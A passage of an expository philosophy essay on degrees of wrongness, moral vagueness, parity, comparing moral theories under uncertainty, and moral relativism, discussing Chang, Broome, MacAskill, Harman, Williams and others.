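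Lawlor grants that scalar theories can guide people to some extent, but argues that abolishing "ought" would still do serious damage. We use obligation to settle what we may expect of one another, as well as to decide what to do ourselves. If Smith owes Jones money, Jones can insist on being repaid without showing that repayment would do more good than anything else Smith could do with the money. For Norcross, whether Jones should insist is a question about consequences. *Degrees and Demands* suggests a position between the two, on which morality does make demands, sometimes in degrees.

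### "Very wrong" and "more obligatory"

Ordinary English gives mixed evidence about whether wrongness comes in degrees. People say "That was very wrong of you" and "What he did was even worse", but "more obligatory" and "more permissible" sound strained. This is puzzling because an act is wrong just when we have an obligation not to do it. If murder is more wrong than lying, not murdering should be more obligatory than not lying.

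The first two phrases are weaker evidence for degrees of wrongness than they seem. "Worse" is the comparative of "bad", not "wrong", so it may compare how bad acts are. "Very" can modify a word for something that is all or nothing. People who call a woman "very pregnant" in her ninth month mean that her pregnancy is far advanced, not that she is more pregnant than someone who conceived last week. "Very wrong" might likewise mean "wrong by a wide margin", which is close to what Hurka means by "seriously wrong".

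We can easily say that one obligation is stronger than another, or that a duty is more pressing, so the oddness of "more obligatory" does not show that all obligations are equal. Similarly, lawyers rarely call murder "more illegal" than shoplifting, but they have no doubt that it is the more serious crime.

The way people talk is good evidence that they compare wrongs, and a Stoic, who thinks this is a mistake, has to explain why nearly everyone makes it. It is weaker evidence about *what* they compare, since the same sentences fit Hurka's view, Norcross's view, and the view that wrongness itself is graded. It also cannot show that anything has the feature being compared. Many people think seven is a luckier number than thirteen, and "luckier" is good English, but numbers are not lucky. An error theorist could say the same about "more wrong".

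### Borderline wrongs

Sometimes it is unclear whether an act is wrong. In *Vague Value* (2014), Tom Dougherty discusses a choice between saving a friend and saving some strangers. You may save your friend if a few strangers will die as a result, but not if very many will. Yet there seems to be no exact number at which saving your friend becomes wrong. If it is permissible when four strangers will die, it is hard to believe that it is wrong when five will. But if one more stranger never made a difference, you could let a million die to save your friend.

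Some philosophers say that sentences about borderline cases are partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, it might be true to degree 0.5 that saving your friend instead of twenty strangers is wrong. This differs from the act being half as wrong as some other act, and from being 50% confident that it is wrong. If Nora breaks a trivial promise out of laziness, it may be completely true that she has done something slightly wrong. If a doctor kills one person to save about twenty, the killing may be a borderline case of wrongdoing, but on Hurka's mixed view it is seriously wrong if it is wrong at all.

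Whether wrongness comes in degrees is a separate question from whether it has borderline cases. A Stoic could think that all wrongs are equal and still be unsure where wrongdoing begins. Wrongs could also vary in seriousness even if the boundary between right and wrong were exact, just as people can be well over or barely over six feet.

The view that truth comes in degrees is also only one theory of vagueness, and a controversial one. Suppose "George is tall" is true to degree 0.5. Then "George is not tall" is also true to degree 0.5, and by the usual rules so is "George is tall and George is not tall". But that sentence contradicts itself, and most of us would call it completely false. Other philosophers think vague words have many acceptable precise meanings, and that a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. Still others think there is an exact number of strangers, but nobody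 can know what it is.

Miriam Schoenfield argued in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016) that if a robust form of moral realism is true, moral vagueness must lie in moral reality and not in our words or our knowledge. It is natural to blame language for the vagueness of "bald", since nobody decided how few hairs make a man bald. A realist can't so easily say this about "wrong", because she thinks that whether you may let twenty strangers die does not depend on how we have decided to use a word. Schoenfield also rejected the view that there is an exact cutoff we cannot know.

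A relativist has less trouble, because a moral code might not cover the case of twenty strangers. But this does not show that the clear cases are relative too. A realist can admit that twenty strangers is a borderline case and still insist that letting a million die to save one friend is wrong by any standard.

### Two careers

Comparisons can also fail when only one person is judging. Leah is choosing between a career as a lawyer and a career as a cellist. She knows a good deal about both, and after long thought neither seems better to her. Are they equally good? Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), discusses a way to test this, which philosophers call the small-improvement argument. Suppose that the law firm offers Leah another $500 a year:

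1. Neither law nor music is better than the other.
2. Law with the extra $500 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra $500 is still not better than music.
4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music.
5. So law and music are not equally good.

If two weights balance exactly, adding a gram to one side tips the scale. Five hundred dollars does not settle Leah's decision, so the careers were not exactly balanced before.

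Perhaps one career is better and Leah can't tell which. This is often so with careers, since nobody knows in advance how her life will go. But Chang thinks you can have the same trouble comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of tea, though you can hardly be ignorant of how they taste to you. You may be unable to say that either tastes better, and a slightly more fragrant tea might not change this.

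On the usual definition, two things are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. By this definition, the argument shows that Leah's careers are incomparable. Chang objects that calling them incomparable makes it sound as if nothing relates them. A cellist might be so bad that law would clearly be the better career for her, and then improve by tiny steps until she plays as well as Leah. Chang argues that no tiny step could turn two careers we can compare into two we cannot, so we must be able to compare law and music for Leah too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, she concludes that there is a fourth way for things to compare, which she calls being *on a par*. She would keep "incomparable" for things that do not compare in any of the four ways.

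The weak point is the claim about tiny steps. It resembles the claim that one more stranger never makes a difference, which led to the absurd result about a million strangers. John Broome instead explained cases like Leah's as cases of vagueness. On his account, it is indeterminate whether law is better than music, and $500 is too little to make it determinate. The first premise of the small-improvement argument is then too strong, because we can say only that neither career is definitely better. Chang's reply resembles Ridge's point about baldness. We could toss a coin to decide whether to call a man bald, but Leah would not feel that a coin had settled which career was better.

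Broome's explanation is simpler, since we have to accept vagueness anyway. Chang's reply describes something real about hard choices, but that may be because Leah's whole life depends on the answer, whereas little depends on whether we call a man bald.

All three explanations are possible for wrongs as well. Betraying a friend's secret may seem neither more nor less serious than stealing $5,000 from an employer. Stealing $5,010 is slightly worse than stealing $5,000, yet it may not seem more serious than the betrayal either. If seriousness were always an exact number, these impressions could not both be right, because the betrayal would have to equal the smaller theft and so be less serious than the larger one. Hurka claims only rough measures, which are enough to rank murder as more serious than a broken promise. The problem is worse for Norcross, who has no separate account of obligation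 to fall back on if he cannot say that one of two acts is better or that they are equally good.

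## Whether two moral views can be put on one scale

Many philosophers think Nora should decide whether to eat the stew by treating moral uncertainty much as she treats uncertainty about the weather, multiplying how serious each possible wrong would be by her confidence that it is a wrong. If a grave wrong counts for 100 and a slight one for 1, eating the stew has an expected wrongness of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and leaving it has an expected wrongness of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she should leave it. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

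The answer depends on the ratio of 100 to 1. If Nora has settled views about everything except animals, she can get a rough ratio by comparing eating meat with wrongs she is sure about. Finding one is much harder when she is unsure between two views that have little in common. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, gives an example about creating people. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness, so they think we have a reason to create happy people. On a person-affecting view, roughly, what matters is how our acts affect people who will exist anyway. The problem of intertheoretic comparison here is whether our reasons to create people, if the first view is true, can be stronger than our reasons to help an existing person, if the second is true.

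### Why the unit is arbitrary

Suppose Nora has some money to give away. She can fund a hospice, a telescope or a school. She is equally confident in two moral views. On view 1 only happiness matters, and the hospice scores 10, the telescope 0 and the school 6. On view 2 only knowledge matters, and they score 0, 4 and 3. If she adds up the scores, the hospice wins with 10, against 9 for the school and 4 for the telescope.

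But someone who holds view 2 could just as well write its scores as 0, 20 and 15. The scores represent how good the options are relative to one another, and we can find them by asking about gambles. On view 2, funding the school is exactly as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of funding the telescope and a 25% chance of funding the hospice. So the school scores 3, which is three quarters of the way from 0 to 4. Multiplying every score by 5 gives the school 15, which is still three quarters of the way from 0 to 20.

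John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a ranking of options and gambles meets a few conditions, numbers of this kind can represent it, but we can choose the zero and the unit freely. If a function *f* represents the ranking, so does *kf* + *c*, for any positive number *k* and any number *c*. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly have different zeros and units, but if one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

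The choice of zero does no harm here. Adding 100 to every score on view 2 raises all three totals by 100. The choice of unit, however, can change the winner:

| View 2's scores multiplied by | Hospice (A) | Telescope (B) | School (C) | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 6 + 3 = 9 | A |
| 5 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 6 + 15 = 21 | C |
| 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 80 = 80 | 6 + 60 = 66 | B |

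If the multiplier is *m*, the totals are 10 for the hospice, 4*m* for the telescope and 6 + 3*m* for the school. The hospice has the highest total if *m* is less than 4/3, the telescope if *m* is more than 6, and the school if *m* is in between. View 2 gives Nora no basis for choosing a multiplier, since it ranks every option and every gamble the same way under all of them.

Economists have long had the same problem comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose Alice prefers coffee to tea, and Bob prefers beer to vodka. We can learn from their choices how each of them ranks drinks and gambles on drinks, but not whether Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord treat the two problems as formally the same and look for a solution to both.

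The parallel is imperfect because we have other evidence about people. We can see that Bob barely notices which drink he gets while Alice is upset for an hour, and we assume that they are built in much the same way. We have no similar evidence for comparing a view about happiness with a view about knowledge.

Groups can also make decisions without comparing anyone's welfare, for example by voting. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) concludes that the once popular claim that social choice requires such comparisons is plainly false when read narrowly, though a broader version survives. Perhaps Nora could likewise find a fair way to decide between her two views without knowing how they compare.

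### Equal influence

Ted Lockhart proposed treating every view's best option as equally good and every view's worst option as equally bad. Economists call the corresponding rule for comparing people's utilities the zero–one rule. View 1's scores have a range of 10 and view 2's have a range of 4, so under Lockhart's proposal Nora would multiply view 2's scores by 2.5. The totals are then 10 for the hospice, 10 for the telescope and 13.5 for the school.

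Lockhart compared equalising the distance between each moral view's best and worst options to an election in which every vote counts equally, however much the voters care. Sepielli replied that the choice of the best and worst options is arbitrary, since one could instead equalise the distance between the best option and the average one. Amartya Sen had made a similar objection to the zero–one rule.

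The proposal also gives too much influence to views on which nearly everything is either fine or terrible. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a murderer is at Sophie's door and she can save her family by lying. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% confident in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. If the worst options on the two views are equally bad, a lie on the second view is as bad as ten billion lives of agony on the first. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second view were only 0.000001%.

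Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Variance depends on every score, not only the highest and lowest. The variances of Nora's two views are about 16.9 and 2.9. Multiplying view 2's scores by about 2.42 makes the variances equal. The totals become 10, 9.7 and 13.3, and the school again scores highest.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their case for variance on what it means for two views to have equal influence. If all the options had the same score on some view, that view could not affect Nora's decision. One way to measure a view's influence is therefore to ask how far its scores are from being all the same. If we plot the three scores as a point in space, its distance from the nearest point with three equal scores depends only on the variance. Another way is to ask how much Nora's decision would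 improve, by the view's own standards, if she became slightly more confident in it. Several measures of spread do well on one of these approaches, but only variance does well on both, so they tentatively conclude that it is the best measure.

Unfortunately, variance depends on how we count options. If Nora can buy the telescope from either of two equally good makers, we could count three options or four. Counting four raises the multiplier from 2.42 to 2.59, though nothing of moral importance has changed. MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each option a size, so that the two ways of buying the telescope share the size that one had before. This works, but someone has to decide how big each option is.

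A problem with both methods is that an option nobody would choose can change which other option wins. Imagine that Nora could also fund a cruel experiment, which scores −90 on view 1 and 3 on view 2. View 1's scores now have a range of 100, so to equalise the ranges she has to multiply view 2's scores by 25. The telescope then wins with 100, against 81 for the school and −15 for the experiment. Equalising variance also makes the telescope win. But it's hard to see why Nora should buy the telescope just because she could also fund a cruel experiment.

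She could avoid this by measuring the spread of scores over every choice she might ever face, not just the options in front of her, but nobody knows what that spread is. In their book, MacAskill and Ord favour measuring only the available options, though without much confidence. In their paper with Cotton-Barratt, they favour the wider measure, and the three point out that the narrow methods can require someone to choose A over B, B over C and, in a third choice, C over A.

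These methods are least plausible as accounts of how views *really* compare. Suppose that only humans matter on one view, while on another animals matter too, and 800 animals are worth as much as 400 humans. It seems natural to value 100 humans at 100 on both views, so that a world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first and 500 on the second. But if this is the best world being compared, equalising the ranges reduces its value on the second view from 500 to 100, and the value of the 100 humans from 100 to 20. Someone who moved from the first view to the second would then have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as she had thought.

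Equalising variance has the same fault. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend it only for choosing between views that cannot be compared, and look for a different account of how to compare views that can be.

### Common ground

If two views agree about something, we might use that to fix the multiplier. The two views about animals agree on the value of humans, so we can use a human life as the unit for both. Nora's views about the money have nothing like this in common. They even disagree about which option is better in every pair of the three.

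She might still be able to compare them through a third view that she also takes seriously. Suppose that on this view happiness and knowledge both matter, and one of view 2's units of knowledge is worth five of view 1's units of happiness. If each good is worth as much on the third view as on the view where it is the only good, the multiplier is 5, and she should fund the school. But she could reasonably think instead that if happiness and knowledge both mattered, they would be incomparable, and then a third view would give her no way to compare the first two.

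Agreement between two moral views can also be misleading, as another example from MacAskill and colleagues shows. Utilitarians count each year of good life equally, while prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose that, for a prioritarian, a life is worth the square root of its length in years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Both views imply that saving both does twice as much good as saving one, but this agreement doesn't show that saving one is equally valuable on both views.

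Saving Annie is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian units. But if Annie and Betty are both 64, saving one of them is still worth 9 to the utilitarian and is worth √73 − √64, about 0.54, to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit is now worth about 16.5 utilitarian units. The two ratios are inconsistent, though we found them in the same way.

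Christian Tarsney proposes comparing two moral views through the kinds of reason they share. If beauty has value on both views, we should assume that it matters equally on both unless we have a reason not to. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes what sceptics deny, since sceptics see no reason to assume anything about how much beauty matters on one view compared with the other.

### A universal scale

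The other possibility is that every view already has a place on a single scale. MacAskill and colleagues support this with another story about Sophie. At first she thinks that her family and friends matter more than strangers. She then comes to think that everyone matters equally. She might do so by deciding that her family matters no more than strangers do, or that strangers matter as much as her family always has.

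Sophie would rank all her options in the same order and give the same answers about gambles on either view. Yet more seems to be at stake on the second view, and it would make sense for her to be disappointed if she came to hold the first. If so, multiplying all of a view's scores by five can turn it into a different view.

MacAskill and colleagues compare choiceworthiness with mass. In a world just like ours except that everything had twice the mass, every pair of scales would tip the same way as it does here. Some philosophers think the two worlds would still differ, because mass is a property each object has in itself and not merely a relation between objects. In the same way, an option could have a certain amount of choiceworthiness in itself, and we could ask how much it would have if one moral view were true and how much if another were.

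This explains what a comparison between views could mean, but does not give Nora a multiplier. She has to divide her confidence among infinitely many versions of view 2, which differ in how much is at stake between the same options. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the usual methods of ethics, such as consulting intuitions about cases, and these methods may well rule out a multiplier of a million. But even small doubts about the multiplier could determine what Nora should do. If she is 99% confident that it is 1 and 1% confident that it is 1,000, the average is about 11, so she should buy the telescope.

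Tarsney also objected that two people could have the same beliefs about how all moral views compare, except that everything is twice as choiceworthy in one person's beliefs as in the other's. Nothing they said or did would show the difference. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the actual choiceworthiness of options determines which scale a person's beliefs are on. They recognise that only moral realists can give this reply.

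Jacob Ross suggested an account that doesn't rely on such properties. Suppose Nora is 10% confident in a view on which A is better than B, and 90% confident in one on which B is better than A, and it is still right for her to choose A. On Ross's account, at least nine times as much is then at stake on the first view as on the second. Riedener has defended the same idea. MacAskill and colleagues object that we can tell that she should choose A only if we already know how much is at stake. This is a fair objection if we are looking for an independent fact about the stakes, but a constructivist may not think there is one.

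A more psychological approach would be to ask what Nora wants. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) considers what people desire on the supposition that a moral view is true. Nora could ask how much she would want the telescope if only knowledge mattered, and how much she would want the hospice if only happiness did. Both desires would be hers, and people often compare their own desires. But the thought that only knowledge matters might depress her so much that she would want everything less. MacAskill and colleagues raised a similar problem for one of Sepielli's proposals, about how strongly Nora would be disposed to blame people.

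### The sceptics

Some philosophers, including James Hudson and Edward Gracely, have argued that we can never compare what is at stake on different moral views. John Broome thinks we almost never can. The most general argument is that a view consists only of its verdicts about options and gambles. These verdicts do not fix a unit, so comparing the units of two views is meaningless, and there is no correct multiplier for converting one into the other.

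The sceptics also point out that comparisons which seem natural can have absurd results. Brian Hedden gives the example of a policy that would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. The policy is right according to total utilitarianism, on which we should maximise total happiness, but wrong according to average utilitarianism, on which we should maximise average happiness. If a unit of happiness counts the same on both views, we should adopt the policy unless our confidence in total utilitarianism is less than about one in 12 billion. MacAskill and colleagues answer that high stakes should carry great weight. When the physicist Edward Teller suggested before the first atomic test that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, his hypothesis deserved attention, however unlikely it was, because so much was at stake. They grant that it is worrying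 if tiny chances of enormous stakes decide what we should do, but say this is a problem for decision theory generally.

MacAskill and colleagues' main reply to the sceptics is that we compare moral views all the time. For example, it seems to make perfect sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic can say that stealing from corporations has only moved up Laura's list of wrongs. The sceptic can also treat Daniel's view of meat as a ranking, in which eating it is about as bad as leaving food on the plate. MacAskill and colleagues respond that a ranking alone could not explain why someone who thinks eating chicken is probably fine should still avoid it in case it is gravely wrong.

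I think this reply defeats the claim that such comparisons are *never* possible, but it may not help Nora with her aunt's money. Laura has changed her mind about one kind of theft but presumably kept her other moral opinions, which provide a scale for measuring the change. The view that only happiness matters and the view that only knowledge matters have no similar background of agreement.

Some recent formal work assumes a common scale. In *Accounting for Context* (2026), which concerns the moral views that guide AI systems, one of the central conditions depends on whether option *a* scores higher on one theory than option *b* does on another. This comparison requires a common zero as well as a common unit. The hospice's 10 on view 1 is more than the telescope's 4 on view 2, but adding 100 to all of view 2's scores would reverse the order. The paper proves that methods which meet this condition,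 when combined with certain ways of changing one's confidence to fit the context, can fail to rank *b* above *a* even when *b* is better on every theory.

If Nora could somehow establish that the multiplier is 5, she should fund the school, even though it is not the best option on either view. If one of the two views is correct, she can be sure that she has not chosen the best option, like Jackson's doctor when she gives the treatment that will almost cure her patient. Nora uses the multiplier to allow for the possibility that either view is true, but even a multiplier of 20 would not be evidence for view 2.

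A multiplier makes no difference to people who are completely certain of a moral view. If Maya and Daniel were each certain about meat, each would give the other's view a weight of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. They could agree on a common scale and still disagree about meat as much as before.

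## Relativism and the comparison of moral codes

If Maya and Daniel are relativists, they think no neutral standard favours either of their codes. Relativists disagree about whether each can then do more than report what the other's code contains, as an anthropologist would. Some think we can use nearly all the usual words to condemn people who live by other codes, and some think certain codes would be inadequate for any human society.

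### Harman's inner judgements

Suppose intelligent visitors from outer space land on Earth. They have no concern for human life or happiness, so the fact that something would hurt us gives them no reason not to do it. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, a translation of his 1975 paper, Harman (2015) says that we would resist them, call them terrible enemies and perhaps try to destroy them. But he thinks it would be odd to say that they *ought not* to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack.

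Harman finds the same oddity in the case of a contented hit man who has learned from childhood to respect the members of his criminal "family" and to despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. If we told him that he ought not to, he would laugh. Harman also thinks we would be misusing the word, because "ought" implies that our moral reasons matter to him, and they don't. We can still call him a criminal and send for the police.

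Harman calls "he ought not to kill Ortcutt" and "it was wrong of him to kill Ortcutt" inner judgements. They relate a particular agent to something the agent might do. "He is evil", "the killing was wrong" and "that institution is unjust" are not inner judgements, and Harman's relativism does not cover them. We can even say that hit men ought not to kill people, if we mean only that it is terrible that they do. Other uses of "ought" are not moral. Detectives waiting at the bank may say that the hit man ought to arrive soon, and someone reviewing his plan may say that he ought to use the back door.

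The argument for treating inner judgements as relative goes roughly like this:

1. If we say that someone morally ought to do something, we imply that he has a reason to do it, and we endorse that reason.
2. People have reasons to act only because of their goals, desires or intentions. Being rational is not enough.
3. So we can make inner judgements only about people who share the relevant goals, desires or intentions with us.
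4. In morality, what we share is an intention to keep to an agreement, on the understanding that others intend to keep to it too.
5. So we make inner judgements relative to an agreement, and only about people who are party to it.

Harman writes the moral "ought" as a relation between an agent *A*, an act *D*, some considerations *C* and some motivating attitudes *M*. It means roughly that *D* is the act *A* has the best reasons to do, given *C* and *M*. Everyone accepts that "ought" is relative to considerations. You ought to go to the meeting given that you promised, but to the funeral given that you are the dead man's only living relative. Harman's view is relativist because it also makes "ought" relative to *M*. We usually leave *M* unstated because we take the attitudes to be shared, but a spy whose friend has found him out can say, "As a citizen you ought to turn me in, but I hope you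 won't." The spy is not making an inner judgement, since he does not endorse the reason he mentions.

Nobody has to sign the agreement or remember making it. Harman compares it to the understanding among members of an orchestra, who can tell when someone has broken it even if they could not write it down. His evidence for the fourth step is that most of us think it worse to harm people than to fail to help them. Everyone, rich or poor, strong or weak, gains if nobody harms anyone. But the rich and strong would gain little from a strict duty to help, because they would have to do most of the helping. People bargaining from these positions would probably settle on a strong rule against harm and a weaker duty to help.

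This explains well why such a bargain would have those terms. But what Harman says about the visitors depends on the first two steps, and the explanation supports neither.

If Harman is right about inner judgements, we lose only the kind of criticism that treats the other person as already having reason to listen. We can still call another moral code unjust and its followers enemies, and Harman explicitly leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

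### Whether "ought" requires a motive

Harman thinks that "it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak because Hitler was beyond the reach of moral considerations. He uses the case of Stalin to reject the more obvious explanation, that the crime was so enormous that "wrong" is an understatement. Someone who believed that Stalin too had millions killed, but reluctantly and in anguish, to prevent an even greater disaster, could say quite naturally that it was still wrong of him.

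The comparison is not conclusive. The Stalin of this story is also much less wicked than Hitler, so "wrong" is less of an understatement in his case. A sentence can also sound too weak and still be true, such as "The Sahara is rather dry."

The premise about reasons allows that people can have reasons to do things they don't feel motivated to do. In his 1978 paper, Harman says that a moral demand also applies to people who fail to accept it only because of ignorance, bad reasoning or a mental defect such as confusion. Bernard Williams held a similar view of reasons in general. On his view, a man who wants gin and mistakes a glass of petrol for it has no reason to drink what is in the glass, however much he wants to. Likewise, a killer who would stop if he thought clearly has a reason to stop. The hit man is supposed to be different because he could know all the facts, reason perfectly and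 still shoot Ortcutt.

William Frankena objects that "reason" is ambiguous. The hit man may have no *motivating* reason to spare Ortcutt but still have a *justifying* reason, which is a reason to think that he ought to spare him. Harman replies that anyone who thinks he ought to spare Ortcutt already thinks that he has reasons for sparing him. If those are justifying reasons too, he thinks only that he has reason to think he ought to spare Ortcutt, and the explanation is circular.

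Those who side with Frankena can avoid the circle by not defining justifying reasons this way. They can say that Ortcutt's life is itself a reason not to kill him, whether or not the hit man could ever be moved by it, and that nothing more basic explains this. Harman finds such reasons mysterious, but in 1975 he simply assumed that reason alone cannot motivate anyone. David Wong, also a relativist, has criticised the claim that moral judgements imply motivating reasons, so relativists do not have to accept Harman's premise.

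*Relativism, Truth, and Testing* describes Harman's discussions with students of a similar case, in which Martians who are invulnerable to our weapons have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming us. He asks whether it would be wrong of them to harm us. One kind of student says no. Another says yes, but gives up that answer when Harman reminds her that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third says she thought he meant no reason of *self-interest*, and she can't see how the Martians could lack a moral reason. Harman takes the first answer as a strong sign that the student is a relativist, and the third as a strong sign that she is not.

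Harman does not discuss a fourth answer, that it would be wrong of the Martians to harm us even though they have no reason to spare us. Someone could give this answer who thinks moral demands are like a law against murder, which applies to everyone in the country, including people with no reason to obey it. Harman thinks morality is different, but the Martian example can't show this, because only readers who already accept his premise will agree that "ought" is out of place. Others will say that the Martians ought to leave us alone, though it may be useless to tell them so.

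### Sentiments and kinds of action

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jesse Prinz thinks an act is right or wrong if and only if some observer has a sentiment of approval or disapproval towards it, and he supports this with studies that link moral judgements to emotions. Since observers' sentiments often conflict, Prinz's relativism, unlike Harman's, allows "that was right" to be true when one person says it and "that was wrong" to be true of the same act when another person says it.

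On this view, it doesn't matter what could motivate the visitors. If we disapprove of their attack and they approve of it, we speak truly when we call it wrong, and so do they when they call it right. We can still condemn them, but we cannot claim to have noticed something about the attack that they have missed.

Many philosophers deny that right and wrong depend on sentiments. One reason for doubt is that people can get used to terrible things. If we slowly came to approve of the attacks, then on Prinz's view "that was right" would become true when we said it. Prinz could appeal to settled dispositions instead of passing feelings, but dispositions can change too.

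J. David Velleman doubts that distant communities can disagree about morality. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2015), he argues that there are many moralities, each valid only locally, but that faultless disagreement is impossible. In his view, if one person accepts a claim and another rejects it, one of them is wrong. He thinks that different moralities can each be valid locally because they have too little in common to disagree.

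One obstacle to comparing moral codes is that communities do not share a list of possible actions. We always act under some description, and communities construct the descriptions. An eighteenth-century gentleman, for instance, could demand satisfaction for an insult. Most of us have never had this option, and we would have no way of forming an opinion about whether a particular insult called for satisfaction. The second obstacle, which Velleman considers more profound, is that reasons for acting depend on a perspective. People in a community need to make sense of one another, and their reasons arise from this need.

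Different communities can address the same general themes, such as how to treat one's family. Velleman compares their moralities to variations on a theme where nothing settles which version is the theme. On this view, it is moot which of two moralities is right. He thinks this should humble us, since the mere possibility of several valid moralities should make us less certain that ours is the only true one.

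The first obstacle seems greatest where we have least need to judge. We may not understand what it was to demand satisfaction, but we understand what it is to shoot a man, as duellists did. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can both recognise a whipping. Velleman therefore has to rely on the second obstacle and claim that the reasons against whipping exist only from some perspectives. That claim is close to Harman's premise about motives, and people who reject the premise will probably reject the claim too.

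Carol Rovane similarly believes that people can live in separate moral worlds, and that teaching and learning between these worlds may be impossible. Yet people sometimes come to think that another society's values are better than their own in some respect. Rovane could say that those people never lived in separate worlds, but then it is unclear how many separate worlds there are.

### Whether the disagreement disappears

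Maya says "Eating meat is wrong", and Daniel says "Eating meat is not wrong." If Maya means that it is wrong by her code and Daniel means that it is not wrong by his, they can both be right. But then they do not disagree, any more than two people in different towns disagree when one says the sun is shining and the other says it isn't. C. L. Stevenson objected that relativists of this kind turn real moral disagreements into pseudo-issues. This is awkward for relativists, because most of them start from the fact that people disagree.

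It applies most directly to contextualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from relativism about truth. For a contextualist, the content of "eating meat is wrong" depends on the context in which someone says it, just as "I am sick" is about whoever says it. Philosophers commonly attribute this view to Harman. Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane hold instead that the content stays the same and only its truth varies. On their view, Maya asserts exactly what Daniel denies, and it is true by her standards and false by his. In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), MacFarlane makes a claim's truth depend on the standards of whoever assesses it, who need not be the person who made it.

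If contextualism is true, Maya has to admit that what Daniel says is true, though she would not use his words to say it. If MacFarlane is right, she can say that Daniel's claim is false, but he can say the same about hers, and each will be correct by their own standards.

Kölbel and MacFarlane's relativism preserves the disagreement between Maya and Daniel, but it is harder to see how that disagreement can be faultless. If neither of them is mistaken, eating meat is both wrong and not wrong. To avoid this contradiction, Kölbel and MacFarlane have to make "mistaken" relative to standards as well. But then Daniel is mistaken by Maya's standards, and she has no reason to call the disagreement faultless while she is judging by them. It looks faultless only to someone who describes both sets of standards without using either.

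Harman discusses a similar contradiction. We normally assume that "eating meat is wrong" is true if and only if eating meat is wrong. If both Maya and Daniel speak truly, eating meat would be both wrong and not wrong. Harman answers that this assumption fails for relative claims. Someone on Saturn may truly say that Harman is moving, but Harman is sitting still by the standard he uses on Earth, so he need not conclude that he is moving.

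Harman's reply to Stevenson is more limited. When two relativists argue about whether it is wrong to hurt animals, Harman says, each presupposes that the other accepts the same relevant moral demands. As long as both accept them, the disagreement is real. If they discover that they don't, they have been talking past each other and should stop arguing. Harman says this meets the objection only partially. It works for people who share a morality, but the disagreements that lead people to relativism are mostly between those who don't.

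Harman treats non-relativists differently. When they say that an act is wrong, they mean that it is wrong absolutely, and their judgements really conflict. Harman would still count each judgement as right if the corresponding relative judgement is right by the speaker's own morality. We are similarly generous to people who talk about motion without realising that all motion is relative. *What Is Harman Style Relativism* objects that Harman has not said enough about how to assign truth conditions for us to know whether he is right about this. His interpretation is certainly generous to people who explicitly deny that they mean "wrong by my code".

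A relativist could also borrow Stevenson's own explanation, that moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes. If Maya wants to close the chicken farms and Daniel wants to keep them open, they can't both have their way, so they have a reason to argue. But two people who want the last slice of cake can't both have their way either, and neither thinks the other is mistaken. Relativists can reply that people *should* think of moral disagreements like this, even if many do not, and surveys suggest that ordinary opinion is mixed. Their view is then a proposal to change how we think about morality, which needs a different defence from a description of how we already think.

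### Outlooks nobody could adopt

In "The Truth in Relativism" (1974), Bernard Williams argued that relativism is right about some outlooks but not others. Our confrontation with an outlook is *real* if the outlook is a real option for us, meaning that we could adopt it without losing our grip on reality. The confrontation is *notional* if we know about the outlook but couldn't adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the outlook of a medieval samurai as an example. Someone today could practise with a sword every morning, but the lords and vassals who gave a samurai's life its meaning are gone.

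Williams thought it appropriate to call an outlook just or unjust in a real confrontation but not in a notional one. His reason seems to be that we use such words to work out how to live, so they serve no purpose when nothing we decide could lead us to live by that outlook. He called this the relativism of distance. He rejected the more common form of relativism, on which an ethical outlook is valid only relative to a society. He thought that in real confrontations relativism merely discourages people from assessing an outlook they might adopt.

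Even if nobody could become a samurai, it is not obvious why we shouldn't call the samurai's outlook unjust. We make judgements for many reasons besides choosing how to live. A historian might want to decide whether the peasants under samurai rule had a legitimate complaint, and their complaint does not become less legitimate because the samurai have gone. Williams may have shown that such judgements are often idle, but they can still be true.

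Williams thought that real confrontations could involve disagreements that reason cannot resolve. Critics also ask whether, if two outlooks have enough in common for people to move from one to the other, this common ground could show which is better. It need not, because a person may be able to convert to a religion without having any argument that should persuade others to convert.

Williams later limited the relativism of distance to the past, so being very different does not by itself exempt contemporary societies from each other's judgement. This change matters for Harman's visitors. By the original test, our confrontation with them may be notional, because humans probably could not adopt complete indifference to human life as a way of living together. But the visitors have landed, and we urgently need to decide what to think of them even if we could not adopt their way of life.

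### What a morality is for

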